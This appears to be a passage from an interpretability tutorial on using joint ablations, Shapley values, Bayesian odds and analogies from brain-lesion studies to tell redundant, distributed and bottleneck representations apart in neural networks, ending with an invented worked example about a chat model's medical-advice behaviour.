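| Loss from ablating one | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Loss from ablating two | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Loss from ablating all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of each pair | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Three-way interaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Gain from restoring A first | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Gain from restoring A last | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Shapley values therefore measure each component's average contribution, but they cannot distinguish redundancy from distribution. The last two rows distinguish the two. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, recommend a similar approach and report, for each component, the gain when it acts alone and the smallest and largest gains across all combinations of the others. They show that a single score per pair can fail completely when the output is the XOR of three inputs. Some standard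 scores are then zero for every pair, even though the output depends on all three inputs.

Shapley values are still useful for finding components that single ablations miss. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested a small network that plays the video game Space Invaders. Removing one output neuron did almost no harm, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single change. The neuron stands for "no action", and the connection suppresses its activity. Without the connection, another input overexcited the neuron and the player froze. Cutting that input as well restored normal play. The neuron had the highest Shapley value in the network, but Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the activations to learn why.

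### Why many successes are weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's view. It multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely each made the result:

$$\frac{P(\text{distributed} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{bottleneck} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{distributed})}{P(\text{bottleneck})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{distributed})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{bottleneck})}$$

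Suppose, for illustration, that a search would find many successful interventions 95% of the time if the representation is distributed and 90% of the time if there is a bottleneck. Finding them multiplies the odds in favor of a distributed representation by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought the two equally likely should now give a distributed representation a probability of about 51%.

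Joint ablation can distinguish some pairs of explanations much better. Suppose that ablating either of two components stops the behaviour, and ablating both does no further harm. If this result is 80% likely under distribution and 10% likely under redundant copies, it multiplies the odds in favour of distribution by 8, which raises a 50% probability to 89%. The result would hardly help to distinguish distribution from a bottleneck, since it is likely under both.

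More successes from the same search add little. Twenty results that each multiplied the odds by 1.06 would together multiply them by about 3 if they were independent. But they are far from independent, because if one vector works through a bottleneck, a search for others with the same later effect will probably succeed too.

The factor of 8 also depends on the 10% estimate. If redundancy would produce the same result 40% of the time, for example because the replacement values often disrupt the surviving copy, the factor falls to 2. Researchers should write down these estimates before running the test, so that the result can't influence them.

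### What lesion studies in biology can teach

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem long before researchers began ablating language models. In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Karl Lashley damaged rats' brains and tested how well they remembered mazes. The rats' memory loss depended mainly on how much of the cortex he removed, not on which part, a pattern known as mass action. He also proposed that intact parts of the cortex could take over from missing ones.

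Mass action, in which larger lesions impair performance more, is consistent with a memory spread evenly over many parts, but separate systems can also produce it. A rat can find its way by sight, smell and touch, and a larger lesion damages more of these systems even if each has its own place in the brain. Likewise, a network's performance may fall steadily as a researcher ablates more of it, even if the network relies on several localized mechanisms.

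Edelman and Gally (2001) drew attention to another possibility, that different structures can do the same job. Biologists call this degeneracy, which is unrelated to the degenerate solutions discussed so far. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* contrasts a boat that has two engines, which is redundant in the engineering sense, with one that has sails and oars, which is degenerate. In a neural network, both would count as redundancy. The difference matters when conditions change, because oars still work when the wind drops, while both engines need fuel. Testing two pathways on varied inputs can show whether they fail together.

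Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why it is hard to identify systems that are each sufficient for the same task. Brain scans of healthy people cannot identify them if several are active at once. Studies of patients with one damaged system can also miss them, because the patients may perform normally. Price and Friston recommend alternating between scans and lesion studies, using both healthy and damaged brains.

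*Modules and brain mapping* (2011) uses the logic of the AND and OR gates described earlier. If each of two regions independently has a 20% chance of damage, 36% of patients would have a deficit if the task needs both regions, and 4% would if either is enough. In the review's example from reading, two patients who each had damage to one of two pathways could read normally, and a patient with damage to both could not. This suggests that either pathway is enough, but there were only three patients. The third patient's damage was also more extensive, so mass action could explain the result too.

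The need to combine lesions and the advice to pair them with recordings of normal activity both apply to neural networks too. But the common inference from needing combined lesions to degeneracy needs more care. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* describes the need for particular combinations of lesions as a hallmark of a degenerate system, yet in the earlier example with ten equal units and a threshold of six, the behaviour also survives any single ablation, although no unit could produce it alone.

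Several obstacles to lesion studies in people don't apply to artificial networks. Neuroscientists can't choose a patient's lesions. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) adds that different people may rely on different systems for the same function, so comparing patients can mislead. Brains also change after an injury. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* distinguishes recovery by relearning from recovery by switching to another system. A network with fixed weights can't relearn, so any compensation comes from existing pathways. Researchers can also copy the network and test every combination of lesions on the same prompts.

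This advantage has limits. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about $10^{43}$. Perfect access also doesn't help much if researchers only remove one part at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe how Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn. Disabling some transistors stopped only particular games from starting, but Jonas and Kording called these results "grossly misleading" because a transistor performs a simple function that isn't specific to any game.

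### A worked case

In this invented example, a chat model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream ends its answers to medical questions with advice to see a doctor. A researcher finds 63 ways to make it add this advice to answers about cooking. Three are patches along learned directions, each in a different group of ten attention heads. The other 60 are orthogonal steering vectors of norm 10. The researcher suspects that the behaviour is widely distributed.

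The model gives the advice when a score for it is at least 3. This score averages 6 on medical questions and 0 on cooking questions. All 63 interventions produce the behaviour, so they don't yet provide evidence about what the behaviour requires.

The researcher starts with the success test. Patches in 300 random groups of ten heads never produce the advice, so the true success rate for random groups is probably below 1%. The three learned patches work on 87% to 91% of new questions. The researcher then copies each group's whole output from a medical question to a cooking question. This raises the score to 5.0 for groups A and B, but only to 0.2 for group C. The patch in group C uses a route that the model does not normally use, so the researcher discards it as a degenerate solution.

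The researcher looks for the shortest steering vector that works and finds one of norm 1.2, which points along the difference between average activations on medical and cooking questions. If a vector works whenever its component along this direction is at least 1.2, then up to $(10/1.2)^2$, or 69, orthogonal vectors of norm 10 can work. The average of all 60 vectors has a norm of only 1.29 and also works, as expected if only one direction matters. The 60 vectors are therefore not evidence of more than one direction.

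Groups A and B and the steering vectors also have nearly the same effect eight layers later. The changes they cause have pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.95, compared with 0.1 for vectors that produce other behaviours, and an effective rank of 1.1. The later stage could be a bottleneck that adds up partial signals from A and B, or A and B could be redundant copies that send it the same signal. Activating either group while holding the other at its value for cooking questions still produces the advice, which rules out A and B being two stages of one chain.

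Next, the researcher ablates the groups on medical questions, using their values from cooking questions.

| Groups left intact | Score | Advice? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.0 | Yes |
| A only | 5.3 | Yes |
| B only | 5.5 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.6 | No |

Ablating A lowers the score by 0.5, ablating B lowers it by 0.7, and ablating both lowers it by 5.4. The interaction is strongly positive, at 5.4 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 4.2. Ablating two random groups together lowers the score by at most 0.3. The Shapley values are 2.6 for A and 2.8 for B, but the range of effects they average is more informative, because restoring A raises the score by 4.7 when B is ablated and by only 0.5 when B is intact. The dose-response curves show the same pattern, since weakening A hardly changes the score while B is intact but steadily lowers it when B is ablated.

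In ordinary runs, both groups respond to every kind of medical question the researcher tries, and neither responds to questions about law or car repair. There is no sign that each carries a different part of the information. If these results are 80% likely when the groups are redundant copies and 10% likely when the representation is distributed across them, the results multiply the odds of redundancy over distribution by 8.

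With B ablated, removing heads from group A one at a time lowers the score by about 0.47 each, so the advice disappears after the fifth. Group A therefore needs at least six of its ten heads. The heads might carry different parts of the information or all carry the same weak signal. To find out, the researcher would have to record each head on a wider range of questions.

The model therefore has two redundant groups of heads, A and B, which act through one later direction. The heads in group A share the work, but the 63 successful interventions do not show that the model represents the behaviour in 63 places, or that it splits the information between the two groups.
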